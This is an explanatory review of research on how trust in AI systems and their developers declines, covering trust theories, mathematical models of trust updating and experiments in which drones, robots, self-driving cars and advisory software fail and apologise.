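# How trust in AI systems and developers is lost: gradual erosion and single violations

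## What trust in AI is, and the different ways it can decline

Trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is the willingness to depend on an AI system, or on the organisation behind it, expecting it to perform or behave well without being able to fully check its behaviour. Psychologists were studying trust between people by the 1950s, and engineers had extended the idea to machines by the 1970s. Early work on trust in machines dealt with equipment such as autopilots and factory controllers, and recent work also covers chatbots, medical software and drones.

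People can lose this trust gradually or suddenly. Gradual erosion is a decline made up of many small losses, none of them decisive. A threshold event is a single event after which trust, or the behaviour that depends on it, changes abruptly. A company that worries only about scandals may neglect the wrong answers its product gives every day, and a regulator that watches only for a steady decline in public opinion may be unprepared for a sudden one.

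### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Much of the later research builds on *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995). The paper defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control it. Being vulnerable means having something to lose, so trust is different from prediction. Employees can predict that a boss will punish whoever brings bad news, but they won't trust him enough to bring it. Trust is also different from cooperation, since people work with colleagues they distrust when a manager would punish any harm those colleagues did.

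Reliance is the act of using or following a system. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review of research on how people use automatic equipment, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Either can occur without the other. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, while a clerk may distrust a program but use it daily because the employer insists. So usage alone does not prove that trust has fallen or held steady.

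Researchers often measure only what people say about their trust or only how they behave. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 experiments and user studies from 2023 to mid-2025. Of these, 24 relied only on participants' self-reports to measure trust, two relied only on behaviour, and seven used a mix of methods. Twelve of the 33 did not define trust. Studies may reach different conclusions about how trust falls because they measured different things.

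Trust belongs to the truster. Trustworthiness belongs to the party that receives the trust, and Mayer and colleagues divide it into three qualities, each of which can vary separately:

- **Ability** is skill within a particular domain. A good analyst may be a poor choice to meet an important client.
- **Benevolence** is the wish to do the truster good, apart from any profit in it.
- **Integrity** is adherence to principles that the truster accepts. A firm that pursues profit at all costs is consistent, but it lacks integrity in the eyes of anyone who rejects that principle.

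A trust violation is an event in which the trusted party falls short of what the truster expected. It is a competence violation if people attribute the failure to inability, and an integrity violation if they attribute it to dishonesty or disregard for rules. The same fault can be either. A chatbot that recommends a wrong dose looks incompetent, but if its maker had known of the fault for months and kept quiet, the error also suggests that the maker is dishonest. Expectancy violation is a broader term for any gap between expected and observed behaviour, including pleasant surprises. Its effect depends on the gap's size, direction and meaning. Bad events also tend to lower trust more than equally large good events raise it, which is called negativity asymmetry.

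Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable or honest the trusted party is. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. As an example of overtrust, they describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a malfunctioning navigation system carry the ship off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Their example of distrust is operators in some paper mills who rejected automatic controllers and so undermined the benefits. A fall in trust can therefore be a correction, so before calling it a loss, one has to know how good the system was and whether people had trusted it too much.

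### Who trusts, and whom

A description of trust in AI is incomplete unless it names who trusts whom or what. Geraci, D'Amico and colleagues (2021), in *Automation Inner Speech as an Anthropomorphic Feature Affecting Human Trust*, cite a formula in which A trusts B to do X, in context Y, at time T. A may be a user, a member of the public or a regulator. B may be the AI system or an organisation, such as the developer that builds the model or the deployer that uses it with customers, patients, citizens or staff. One company may be both developer and deployer.

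Users see the system at work, so its errors can directly reduce their trust in its ability. In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026), 50 licensed American pharmacists checked whether pills matched a prescription, with help from software that was right about 79% of the time. They rated their trust from 0 to 100 after every assisted trial. When the software wrongly rejected a correct drug, trust fell most if it had also interrupted a pharmacist who had just accepted that drug, about two points more than if its opinion had been on screen from the start.

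Knowles and Richards (2021) point out in *The Sanction of Authority* that most people are "subject to AI" rather than users of it, often without knowing it. They cannot test the systems that affect them, so their trust has to depend on whether rules exist and whether somebody visibly enforces them. Suppose the residents of a town learn from the news that faulty software has been ranking housing applications, and that no authority has questioned the supplier. Most of them never used the software, yet they now have a reason to distrust it, its supplier and the arrangements meant to protect them. Knowles and Richards add that this kind of distrust produces no market signal, because the people affected have no product to stop buying. In their view, the public has good reason to withhold trust until regulators can hold developers and deployers to account.

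Regulators mostly judge organisations. Spronk, Stoopendaal and Robben (2019), in *An empirical study of how the Dutch healthcare regulator first formulates…*, interviewed 11 health inspectors about trust in the organisations they inspect. One said that trust in a care provider diminishes as soon as the facts show fraud, which is a clear integrity violation. The inspectors based trust on integrity, transparency, ability to learn, acceptance of feedback, actual change in behaviour, and information about context. Several of these concern what an organisation does after a failure, so a regulator may forgive the failure and still punish the response to it. The study concerns health care, not AI, and the inspectors disagreed about whether to start from trust. Some began every inspection that way, and one thought this naïve.

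Separating the system from its developer also avoids crediting a machine with benevolence or integrity, which Knowles and Richards find "oddly anthropomorphic". Lee and See base trust on a machine's performance (what it does), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it). The intentions involved are the designers', so an integrity violation will usually reduce trust in a company, even when the evidence comes from the product.

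It is unclear how far trust in an AI system carries over to its developers, or the reverse. Abramson and colleagues reviewed 33 studies and single out one on drones, in which people who found the system easier to understand also rated its engineers higher on ability, benevolence and integrity. Those ratings in turn influenced their intention to use it. Attitudes toward people and institutions can also affect trust in AI. *Conditional Values* (2026), a survey-based study of attitudes to AI, cites some research that ties public trust in AI to attitudes toward governments and corporations, and other work that finds distrust of humans can, under some conditions, raise trust in AI. Spillover is distrust that spreads to systems or companies that had no part in the failure.

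### Four shapes of decline

The numbers in the table below are invented. Each month, a person rates their trust in an AI system from 0 to 100. In the two "sudden drop" rows, the system fails badly between months 2 and 3. The perceived-risk column shows, on the same scale, how dangerous the person thinks it is to use the system.

| Shape | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 | Month 6 | Perceived risk | Using it in month 6? |
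|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow slope | 70 | 66 | 62 | 58 | 54 | 50 | 40 | Yes |
| Sudden drop that recovers | 70 | 70 | 45 | 58 | 66 | 70 | 40 | Yes |
| Sudden drop that lasts | 70 | 70 | 45 | 47 | 49 | 50 | 40 | Yes |
| Small losses, then abrupt withdrawal | 70 | 66 | 62 | 58 | 54 | 50 | 52 | No |

Trust can decline gradually without any memorable incident, and one part of it can fall while another rises. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports a three-wave survey in which ratings of AI's reliability rose, while the average rating for data safety fell from 5.5 in the second wave to 4.9 in the third. A single question about "trust" might have shown no change.

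Whether trust recovers after a sudden drop depends partly on the fault. Lee and See report that trust declines and then recovers after an acute failure, such as a breakdown that someone repairs. With a chronic failure, such as a permanent software bug, trust keeps declining until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it. Explaining the failure may also help. In the experiment *When Robots Say No* (2025), 38 people rated a robot repeatedly before and after it broke their trust. Among the 19 who received an explanation, trust at the end was not detectably different from its level before the violation, while among the other 19 it was still lower. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a modest lasting loss among those who received an explanation.

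In the abrupt withdrawal, use stops suddenly even though trust ratings fall exactly as they do in the slow decline. This can happen in the model of Mayer and colleagues, where a person compares their trust with the risk they perceive and takes the risk only while trust is greater. Someone whose trust is 54 when the perceived risk is 52 keeps using the system, but stops if trust falls by four points. That last loss was no bigger than the earlier ones, but an observer who saw only the behaviour would probably look for one dramatic cause. In the model, a person can also withdraw without losing any trust, because the same trust may no longer be enough if the stakes rise. A lawyer can keep letting a chatbot draft emails but refuse to use it for a court filing.

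Withdrawal can then keep trust low. Lee and See suggest that people who have gone back to manual control can no longer watch the automation work, which may be why their trust fails to recover fully once the machine improves. They also cite some evidence that trust itself drops steeply once reliability falls below a certain level, though estimates of that level range from 90% to 60%, depending on the system and the setting. (Formal models of how trust changes build on observations like these.)

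### What data would tell the shapes apart

Someone who measured trust only in months 1 and 6 would find the same 20-point fall in three of the four rows, and no change in the row with the recovery. Repeated measurement, before and after the event, is therefore the minimum. The baseline matters as much as the later readings. Chen, Luo and Yin (2025), in *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, adopt a definition under which any rise above the level just after a violation counts as trust repair, and only a return to the earlier level counts as complete repair. Without the earlier reading nobody can say which has happened. (More broadly, trust repair also names the actions meant to bring about that rise: an apology, an explanation, a correction or outside verification.)

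Trust is difficult to measure repeatedly during an interaction. A standard questionnaire on trust in automation has 12 items, and interrupting people to complete it can alter the interaction being studied, so researchers tend to save it for the end. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) offers a three-item version for this reason. A rating taken only at the end can miss rapid changes in trust, and a good or bad outcome may influence it.

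The readings should also come from the same people, because only individual records show whether each person's trust fell gradually or suddenly. If two in every hundred customers experience a serious failure each month and lose all their trust at once, the company's average will fall smoothly even though no customer's trust eroded gradually.

A comparison group of similar people unaffected by one company's incident helps separate the incident's effect from a general change in attitudes toward AI. Only a long follow-up can show whether a drop in trust lasts. Workplace studies show that both are feasible outside a laboratory. Mayer and Davis (1999), in *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, followed employees' trust in top management for 14 months. Within that period they ran a nine-month quasi-experiment (a test of a real change without full random assignment)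 and found that a more acceptable appraisal system raised trust. Such designs are uncommon. Korsgaard, Kautz and colleagues (2018), in *Conceptualising time as a level of analysis*, judged that evidence on how trust changes over time lagged behind the theory.

### What each method tends to miss

Experiments give the best evidence on cause because the researcher decides who sees a failure and when, but most are short. Chen and colleagues measured the trust of 512 people at the start, after an AI doctor gave questionable advice, and after it tried to make amends, but participants had to look at the first scene for only 15 seconds and the second for 35. A one-hour experiment can establish that trust drops and begins to recover, but it cannot show years of drift or whether the recovery survives the following week.

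If a short study finds little decline in trust, that is weak evidence about what happens over a year of use. *Authorship Drift* (2026) tracked 302 people in a writing session with a language model, and classed the trust of 76.5% as stable, 15.6% as increasing and only 1.0% (three people) as decreasing. Field studies can find patterns that take longer than a session to develop. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) cites one in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI system over time while recognising its imperfections.

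Surveys cover the long periods that experiments leave out. Many report net trust, the share of people who trust a company minus the share who distrust it. A yearly survey can detect a gradual decline, but it will miss a drop that recovers within weeks, and it may make a sudden, lasting drop look gradual. Surveys that use a new sample each year also cannot track individuals. Usage records are much more precise about timing, down to the day customers left, but they measure reliance, so they would not show months of falling trust before an abrupt withdrawal.

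Unlike the numbers, case histories record who knew what, in which order, and which decision followed. But people write the history of a company or an agency because of a rupture, and a slow loss of confidence seldom has a clear starting date. Companies that had a similar failure and kept their customers also attract fewer histories. A collection of cases will therefore contain many threshold events even if these are rare, so it can explain how a rupture unfolds but not how often trust ends in one.

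## What theories of trust predict about small failures and single violations

### Whether bad news outweighs good news

The best-known theory of how people lose trust comes from research on nuclear power. *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, by the psychologist Paul Slovic (1993), proposed an asymmetry principle, which holds that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. If he is right, one bad incident can cancel out a long record of good conduct, and we would expect people to lose trust in sudden drops and regain it in small steps.

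Slovic tested the principle with a questionnaire that asked how far each of 45 hypothetical events at a nuclear power plant would raise or lower respondents' trust in the plant's managers. Some events came in opposite pairs, such as good and poor record-keeping. In *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, Eiser and White (2006) reanalysed the answers on a scale from −7 to +7. Bad events lowered trust by 4.73 points on average, and good events raised it by 3.07. The effects varied a lot within each group. Falsified records and a cover-up were among the most damaging events, while a serious accident that the plant brought under control reduced trust far less.

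Slovic's explanation is partly that bad events are easier to notice. An accident or a lie happens on a particular day, while a day of safe operation is hard to notice. Eiser and White later divided the 45 items into single events and standing policies, and the results fit this explanation. Bad events changed trust about twice as much as good events (5.10 points against 2.50), but the gap between bad and good policies was much smaller (4.35 against 3.64). In a second study designed for this comparison, good and bad policies had almost the same effect. An AI company may therefore gain more trust from a standing commitment to outside testing than from news of one test that went well.

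The questionnaire is a weak guide to how trust changes over time. In *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992*, Slovic (1998) explains that respondents rated each event as though it were the only one, so their answers can't show how ten small failures add up. Respondents were also predicting their own reactions to invented news. In *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations*, Conchie and Burns (2008) found results consistent with the asymmetry among 393 student nurses, but they too used an experimental survey.

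Other researchers suspected that the asymmetry had more to do with nuclear power than with trust in general. People accept news more readily when it fits what they already believe, which psychologists call confirmatory bias, and many respondents may have disliked the industry from the start. In *New Information and Social Trust*, Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002) ran two surveys, on the nuclear and food industries. People who distrusted an industry reported less trust than others after both good and bad news. In the nuclear survey, distrustful people also found bad news more informative than good.

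Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, tried to separate the two explanations by asking 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Those with clear views for or against it interpreted events to fit those views. Among people with intermediate views, bad events still had more effect than good ones, so prior attitudes don't explain the whole asymmetry, though they can reverse it. Eiser and White describe a study that attributed the same 12 events either to the nuclear industry or to the pharmaceutical industry, which respondents viewed more favourably. Bad news had more effect than good news for nuclear power, but less for pharmaceuticals.

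Evidence from real events also counts against a simple version of the asymmetry principle. Eiser surveyed attitudes to nuclear power shortly before the 1986 Chernobyl accident, and he and his colleagues contacted the same people again afterwards. Opposition had grown only modestly, and people's earlier attitudes predicted their later ones well. In Britain, trust in the people managing the risks of biotechnology fell between 1996 and 1999, after a run of bad news about the technology. According to *Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers*, it then rose sharply by 2002, although the principle predicts a slow recovery.

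The asymmetry is therefore real, but it depends on what people already think. If the same is true for AI, an incident will confirm the views of people who already distrust the company, and committed users will tend to explain it away. Bad news would most clearly outweigh good news among the undecided, who may be numerous when a technology is new.

### Surprise and its meaning

A failure may also matter because nobody expected it. The communication researcher Judee Burgoon developed expectancy violations theory from the late 1970s, at first to explain how people react when somebody stands too close to them. According to A First Look, a companion site to a communication textbook, people form expectations from the setting, the relationship and the other person's characteristics. When behaviour departs from those expectations, they notice it and judge it good or bad. If its meaning is unclear,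 they consider who did it, especially how that person could benefit or harm them. A First Look adds that the nature of the act usually matters more than the rewards the person can offer, unless those rewards are exceptionally high or low.

Applied to AI, the theory implies that a wrong answer should damage trust more if the developer advertised the system as an expert than if the developer warned that it makes mistakes. A user who benefits a lot from a chatbot should be more forgiving of an odd reply than one who benefits little. As repeated small failures lower users' expectations, further failures should surprise them less, so trust should erode more slowly.

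An early test, *Nonverbal expectancy violations and conversational involvement* (1989), used 51 pairs of people in one experiment and 60 in another. One member of a pair, following the researchers' instructions, became noticeably more or less involved in the conversation. Partners found the more involved person more attractive, credible and persuasive, whether or not that person had much to offer. The meaning of the behaviour affected their judgements much more than the person's standing did.

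The theory's predictions about unpleasant surprises have less support. In *Application of Expectancy Violations Theory*, Burgoon, Bonito and colleagues (2016) had people make decisions with animated computer characters. Characters that surprised people pleasantly earned better ratings on several measures, but those that surprised them unpleasantly did no worse than characters that were as bad as expected. This should discourage companies that hope to protect themselves by lowering expectations.

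More recent evidence on AI advice does show that the size of the surprise matters. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used an AI system for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 trials, participants learned whether the AI had been right and rated how likely it was to be right in future. The odds that they changed their rating were almost four times as high when the result was as far as possible from their previous belief as when it matched that belief. This is only an association, since the experiment did not vary surprise independently of other factors.

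Neither surprise nor error necessarily reduces trust. Eiser and White report an experiment in which managers of a nuclear plant gained trust when they shut it down and warned residents because of an alarm that turned out to be faulty. Trust fell heavily only when the managers had missed a real danger and concealed it. But participants judged single incidents, and a plant that raised false alarms every week would probably not keep gaining trust.

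### Why one dishonest act can outweigh many errors

In *A schematic model of dispositional attribution in interpersonal perception*, the psychologists Reeder and Brewer (1979) explained why observers draw stronger conclusions from some acts than from others. People assume that a highly skilled person can perform well or badly, but that an unskilled person can only perform badly. A chess master may lose through carelessness, but a beginner can't play like a master, so one brilliant game is good evidence that a player is skilled, while one blunder is poor evidence that they aren't.

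People learn more about someone's character from a dishonest act than from an honest one, because they expect honest people to behave honestly nearly all the time but expect dishonest people to do so too whenever it pays. A developer that reports minor faults has therefore not proved much, since a dishonest developer would report them too. Concealing a serious fault is much harder to reconcile with honesty.

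Later research on impressions of people broadly agrees. *The boundary conditions of the liking bias in moral character judgments* reviews studies in which new information about someone's morality changed impressions more than new information about competence or sociability. The effect may depend on how bad the act is. In the four studies in *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly*, which examined moderate traits and behaviour, participants thought a moral person was more likely to behave badly than an immoral person was to behave well. Many honest people commit small evasions, so by this reasoning a company that exaggerates its product's merits in an advertisement should lose less trust than one that falsifies a safety test.

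Reeder and Brewer wrote about people, and their account of skill may fit software badly. A doctor who prescribes the wrong dose may have been tired. If a program recommends the wrong dose, it may well do so again for the next patient with the same symptoms, so one error could be better evidence about a program than about a doctor. (Experiments that compare competence and integrity violations by AI systems put the distinction to a direct test.)

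### Adding up successes and failures

None of these theories gives a size for the loss. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, offer an equation that does. It reproduces three regularities from earlier experiments: trust depends on what it was a moment ago, failures usually affect it more than successes, and it settles down with experience. In the model,

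trust = a / (a + b)

where *a* is the accumulated weight of successes and *b* that of failures. Each success adds a fixed amount to *a*, and each failure adds a fixed amount to *b*. The starting values represent the attitude a person brings to the system. (Formally, trust follows a Beta distribution, a probability curve confined to values between 0 and 1, and the formula gives its average.)

Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 19 and *b* is 1, so trust is 19/20, or 0.95, and each success has a weight of 1. A failure that also has a weight of 1 lowers trust to 19/21, or 0.905, and 19 successes in a row restore it to 0.95. A failure with a weight of 10 lowers trust to 19/30, or 0.633, and restoring it to 0.95 takes 190 successes in a row.

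In the Beta model, high trust falls more after a failure than it rises after a success, even when the two have equal weights. Starting from 0.95, a success would add 0.002 and a failure would subtract 0.045, because someone who already expects success learns little from another one. A larger reaction to bad news is therefore not, on its own, evidence of bias. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, found that an automated aid's errors changed trust roughly three times as much as its correct advice. Equal weights in the Beta model would produce a threefold difference at a trust of 0.75.

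The same failure lowers an experienced user's trust less than a new user's. Suppose a new user has the same trust of 0.95 but a tenth of the evidence behind it (*a* = 1.9, *b* = 0.1). A single failure with a weight of 1 lowers this user's trust to 0.633, the same level the experienced user reached after a failure with a weight of 10. Two people who give identical answers in a survey can therefore react very differently to the same mistake.

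The order of events does not affect the final level of trust. Ten failures with a weight of 1 leave trust at 0.633, as does one failure with a weight of 10. Gradual erosion and a single violation can therefore do equal damage, although each additional small failure lowers trust by less than the one before.

Over a very long period, a person's starting attitude stops mattering, and their trust approaches a level that depends on how often the system succeeds and how heavily they weigh its failures. If a system succeeds 95% of the time, someone who weighs successes and failures equally ends up at 0.95. Someone who weighs each failure ten times as heavily as a success ends up at about 0.66, much less trust than the system's record deserves. Returning to 0.95 would take 190 successes in a row, and at that success rate the chance of such a run is below one in 10,000.

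Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who worked with four simulated drones for 100 trials. The drones looked for threats and were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. For each person, they fitted the model to data from the other 38 participants, that person's first ten trust ratings and one in every ten ratings after that. The model's typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. For most participants, failures had a larger fitted weight than successes.

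Most people's trust followed the course the model predicted, but some people's fluctuated widely, and four people reported almost no trust throughout. The session lasted about an hour, the drones' reliability never changed, and every failure was a mistake in detecting threats. The test therefore supports the model as a description of how trust responds to many similar errors. It provides no evidence that a weight of 10 is right for a scandal, and the equation can't predict which failures will have a large weight.

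### Judging what kind of developer it is

One possible explanation for those weights is that people use incidents to judge what kind of developer they are dealing with. *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust* (2023) takes a related approach, in which a person is uncertain what the AI agent is like and their trust changes as their beliefs about it change. A model with only two types of developer is enough to show the difference between an ordinary incident and a dishonest act. All the numbers in this two-type model are illustrative.

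Suppose a user starts out 95% sure that a developer is careful. Careful developers have an incident in 10% of months and careless ones in 15%. The user counts only the months with an incident.

A belief of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1 that the developer is careful. An incident is 1.5 times as likely with a careless developer as with a careful one, so each incident divides the odds by 1.5. After five incidents the odds are 2.5 to 1, a belief of 0.71. After ten they are about 1 to 3, a belief of 0.25. The table compares this with the Beta model, with starting values of *a* = 19 and *b* = 1 and a weight of 1 for each incident.

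| Incidents so far | Trust in the Beta model | Belief that the developer is careful |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| 1 | 0.905 | 0.927 |
| 2 | 0.864 | 0.894 |
| 3 | 0.826 | 0.849 |
| 4 | 0.792 | 0.790 |
| 5 | 0.760 | 0.714 |
| 6 | 0.731 | 0.625 |
| 7 | 0.704 | 0.527 |
| 8 | 0.679 | 0.426 |
| 9 | 0.655 | 0.331 |
| 10 | 0.633 | 0.248 |

The two columns measure different things, but their patterns of decline can be compared. In the Beta model, each new failure reduces trust less than the last. In the two-type model, the losses grow until belief is near one half, because the user is confident at first and treats early incidents as bad luck. Researchers could tell the models apart by exposing people to a series of identical failures and checking whether later ones reduce trust more or less than earlier ones.

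Now suppose the developer is either honest or dishonest, again with a starting belief of 0.95 that it is the better type. An honest developer conceals 1% of its incidents and a dishonest one conceals 50%. Because a dishonest developer is 50 times as likely to conceal a given incident, one proven concealment lowers the odds of honesty from 19:1 to 0.38:1, and belief in the developer's honesty falls to 0.28. It would take between nine and ten ordinary incidents to lower belief in the developer's care by as much.

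The concealment also changes what the user should expect next. One concealment raises the chance that the developer would hide its next incident from 3.5% to more than a third. Eight ordinary incidents raise the chance of an incident in a given month only from 10.3% to 12.9%, because careful and careless developers have incidents at fairly similar rates. The calculation reflects Reeder and Brewer's distinction, in that an act is informative when one type of developer commits it far more often than the other. If honest developers concealed trivial matters 20% of the time, such a concealment would lower the user's belief that the developer is honest only to 0.88.

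The result depends heavily on whether the user also counts the months without an incident. Such a month is slightly more likely if the developer is careful (90% against 85%), and about seven of them cancel one incident. A careless developer would typically have eight incidents in 53 months, and a user who also counted the 45 quiet months would still be 91% sure that the developer was careful. But a user who counts only incidents will eventually lose trust in every developer, even careful ones. Slovic's point about unnoticed days of safe operation suggests that many people lean towards counting only incidents.

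Neither model represents the distorting effect of news coverage, which determines which incidents people hear of. A reader who sees ten articles about one incident may react as though there had been several. The models also leave out emotion, so they don't cover a user who leaves in anger after a betrayal without weighing any evidence. They don't include forgetting either, so a failure from years ago weighs as much as yesterday's. Biswas and colleagues include models in which older outcomes gradually lose influence, and under that assumption recovery would take fewer successes than in the worked examples.

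### How gradual loss can produce sudden behaviour

Suppose the user in the two-type model leaves once their belief that the developer is careful drops below 0.5. The user stays through seven ordinary incidents, which lower that belief to 0.527, and leaves after the eighth, which lowers it to 0.426. The belief had already fallen by 0.42 before the eighth incident.

This threshold follows from weighing gains against losses. *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust* treats reliance as a choice made by comparing the expected value of accepting an AI agent's decision with that of not accepting it. In the two-type model, suppose a careful developer's product brings a gain, a careless developer's product brings an equal loss, and leaving brings neither. The user should then stay while their belief that the developer is careful is above 0.5. If the loss would be four times the gain, the threshold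 rises to 0.8 and the user leaves after the fourth incident. A developer could therefore lose its hospital customers long before it lost people who use the same product to plan holidays.

Thresholds also depend on the alternatives. Yang and colleagues cite earlier findings that people use automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves, and take manual control when their self-confidence is higher. An experienced translator might therefore give up on a translation program while a tourist with the same opinion of it keeps using it. A rival product that improves could have the same effect as growing self-confidence, drawing users away without any new failure. (Regulators and legislators can have thresholds too, though theirs also depend on legal powers and votes.)

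In the honesty example, a single proven concealment lowers belief from 0.95 to 0.28, so a user with a threshold of 0.5 leaves at once. Usage records would look the same whether the user left after this concealment or after the eighth ordinary incident, but earlier measurements of trust would differ.

Even those measurements may contain artificial jumps. In the experiment that Biswas and colleagues reanalysed, 67.3% of the ratings did not change after participants learned whether the AI had been right. In one of the models they compared, people revise a rating only when their underlying belief has moved far enough from it. Suppose someone in the Beta example revises a rating only after a shift of at least 10 points. The first two failures lower underlying trust from 95 to 86 without changing the rating. The third lowers it to 83 and the rating drops by 12 points, so a researcher would record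 one sharp fall after a failure no worse than the two before it.

Biswas and colleagues could not establish how common this is. An unchanged rating may mean that the person's belief didn't change, that it changed only slightly, or that they were tired of adjusting the slider. When they simulated people who followed the threshold rule, their method identified the rule correctly only 48% of the time, because ten ratings per task are too few to distinguish it from the other rules.

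## Experiments in which an AI system fails once or repeatedly

Theory doesn't settle whether a system's tenth failure should reduce trust more or less than its first. Researchers can test this by making a system fail on purpose. Typically, participants work with a system that performs well, rate their trust in it, watch it fail and rate their trust again. Most of these experiments include only one failure, so they measure sudden drops in much more detail than gradual erosion.

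In an influential early experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), people watched an algorithm and a human make forecasts. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* (Han and Ko, 2025) reports that participants who saw both make the same error avoided the algorithm more readily, even when it forecast better than the human. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. One explanation is that people expect machines to be flawless, so they take a single mistake as proof that the machine doesn't work but excuse the same mistake in a person as a lapse. If that were generally true, people would often lose trust in an AI system at its first visible error.

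### How far one failure lowers trust

Han and Ko gave 294 South Korean adults three rounds of advice about a hypothetical investment, from either an AI system or a human expert. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each round. In round 2, about two thirds of them received bad advice and then saw that their fund had lost money. The error lowered their trust by about 0.95 points relative to participants whose adviser had stayed accurate, roughly a fifth of the starting level of 4.5.

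By round 3 the gap had almost closed. Among people who saw the error, trust was 4.73 for those who received no explanation, up from 4.55 in round 1, and 4.75 for those who received one, up from 4.50. Trust also rose among people who had seen no error, from 4.60 to 4.88, so some of the apparent recovery may just reflect growing familiarity with the task.

Han and Ko's claim that the explanation led to a stronger recovery is doubtful. The two groups that saw the error gave similar ratings at the start and at the end, so any difference in how much they recovered must come from their round 2 ratings, which they gave before the explanation appeared.

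Failures in a more dangerous setting lowered trust further. In *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022) showed people first-person videos of a search through abandoned buildings. A small drone flew ahead and reported on each floor. It reported that the second floor was clear, but the searcher then ran into a thief or a smoking bomb there. Among 64 civilians, average trust on a six-point scale fell from 4.45 to 2.73 and later rose to 3.29. Among 65 military personnel, it fell from 4.19 to 2.71 and later rose to 3.43.

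Participants gave the last of these ratings just after the drone's next piece of advice, before they knew whether it was right, so their trust had begun to recover without new proof that the drone was competent. Civilians regained 0.80 points with an apology and 0.34 even without one. Kox and colleagues suggest that every moment without a new danger may have reassured them. The apology had no detectable effect on the military group, some of whom explained afterwards that soldiers readily admit a mistake but seldom say sorry for it.

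Each participant watched two searches, with a different drone in each. One drone gave plain advice and the other attached a level of certainty, such as 70%. Civilians trusted the two drones equally at first. After the error, they rated the one that gave a level of certainty 0.43 points higher. Expectancy violation theory would predict this, since a warning that the drone might be wrong makes its error less surprising. However, the researchers could not detect the same effect in the military group.

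Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, used a real four-legged robot. Thirty students asked it to fetch foam bricks for a wall and, in a separate task, to count the bricks left in a store. In each task the robot succeeded once and then failed once. In the fetching task, the students' trust, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 65.3 before they worked with the robot, 76.5 after the success and 57.0 after the failure. The robot then displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance, and trust rose to 65.6. In the counting task, the ratings after success, failure and apology were 74.2, 54.1 and 61.8.

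After the apology, students regained 44% of their lost trust in one task and 38% in the other. It is unclear how much of this recovery the apology caused, because every student received it and the drone experiment showed that some trust returns without one. The students' answers to individual questions suggest that the apology mainly made the robot more likeable. After the apology in the fetching task, their ratings of the robot's warmth recovered fully, but their ratings of its competence recovered only in part.

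In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) studied 40 drivers in a simulator. The car drove itself along a motorway, and the drivers could watch YouTube videos. During the last of three 15-minute drives, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. The drivers rated their trust aloud from 1 to 7 eight times per drive. Trust fell by 31% on average when the swerves came early in the drive and by 35% when they came late. When the swerves came early, there was time to track the recovery, and trust returned to its original level before the drive ended.

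In another part of the experiment, trust fell just as far without an outright failure. Each driver had already done one drive in fine weather and one in heavy rain. In the rain, the car drifted slightly towards the lane markings and the drivers believed that part of their pay was at risk. Average trust was 5.72 in fine weather and 3.77 in the rain, which is 34% lower. Drivers also took manual control more often in the rain (3.3 times against 1.3) and spent less time looking at the videos (27% against 42%). They may have been reacting to the danger as much as to the quality of the automation.

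Errors had a smaller effect when people had to find them for themselves. In an online experiment by Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, 2026), 218 people read six job applicants' CVs and saw a program's estimate of each applicant's suitability. Three estimates were accurate and three were 40% too low, but nobody told the participants which were wrong. Average trust on a five-point scale was 2.97 after accurate estimates and 15% lower, at 2.53, after wrong ones.

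Participants also rated how closely each estimate matched what they had expected. After controlling for these ratings, the researchers detected no remaining effect of accuracy on trust. Wrong estimates seem to have lowered trust because they were surprising. The evidence is only suggestive, because participants rated surprise and trust at about the same time, and the researchers settled on this explanation after registering a different analysis plan.

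### Failures that people do not notice

In one experiment, trust rose after a failure. Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch (2025), in *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, asked 42 people to predict which of six targets an industrial robot arm would move towards. For two of the three groups, a screen on the robot displayed eyes or arrows directed at the target. The third group saw neither. In the second of three blocks of trials, the eyes and arrows twice pointed the wrong way. Participants trusted the robot more after that block than before it, and their trust rose again after the third.

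This is poor evidence that errors can increase trust. The groups did not differ detectably, and trust also rose in the group that saw no cues. Only nine of the other 28 people noticed the misleading cues, and 20 of the 28 said they used the cues sometimes at most. Trust probably rose because participants were getting used to the arm. It had fallen during the first block, when the cues worked perfectly, so first contact with a machine can disappoint people even if nothing goes wrong.

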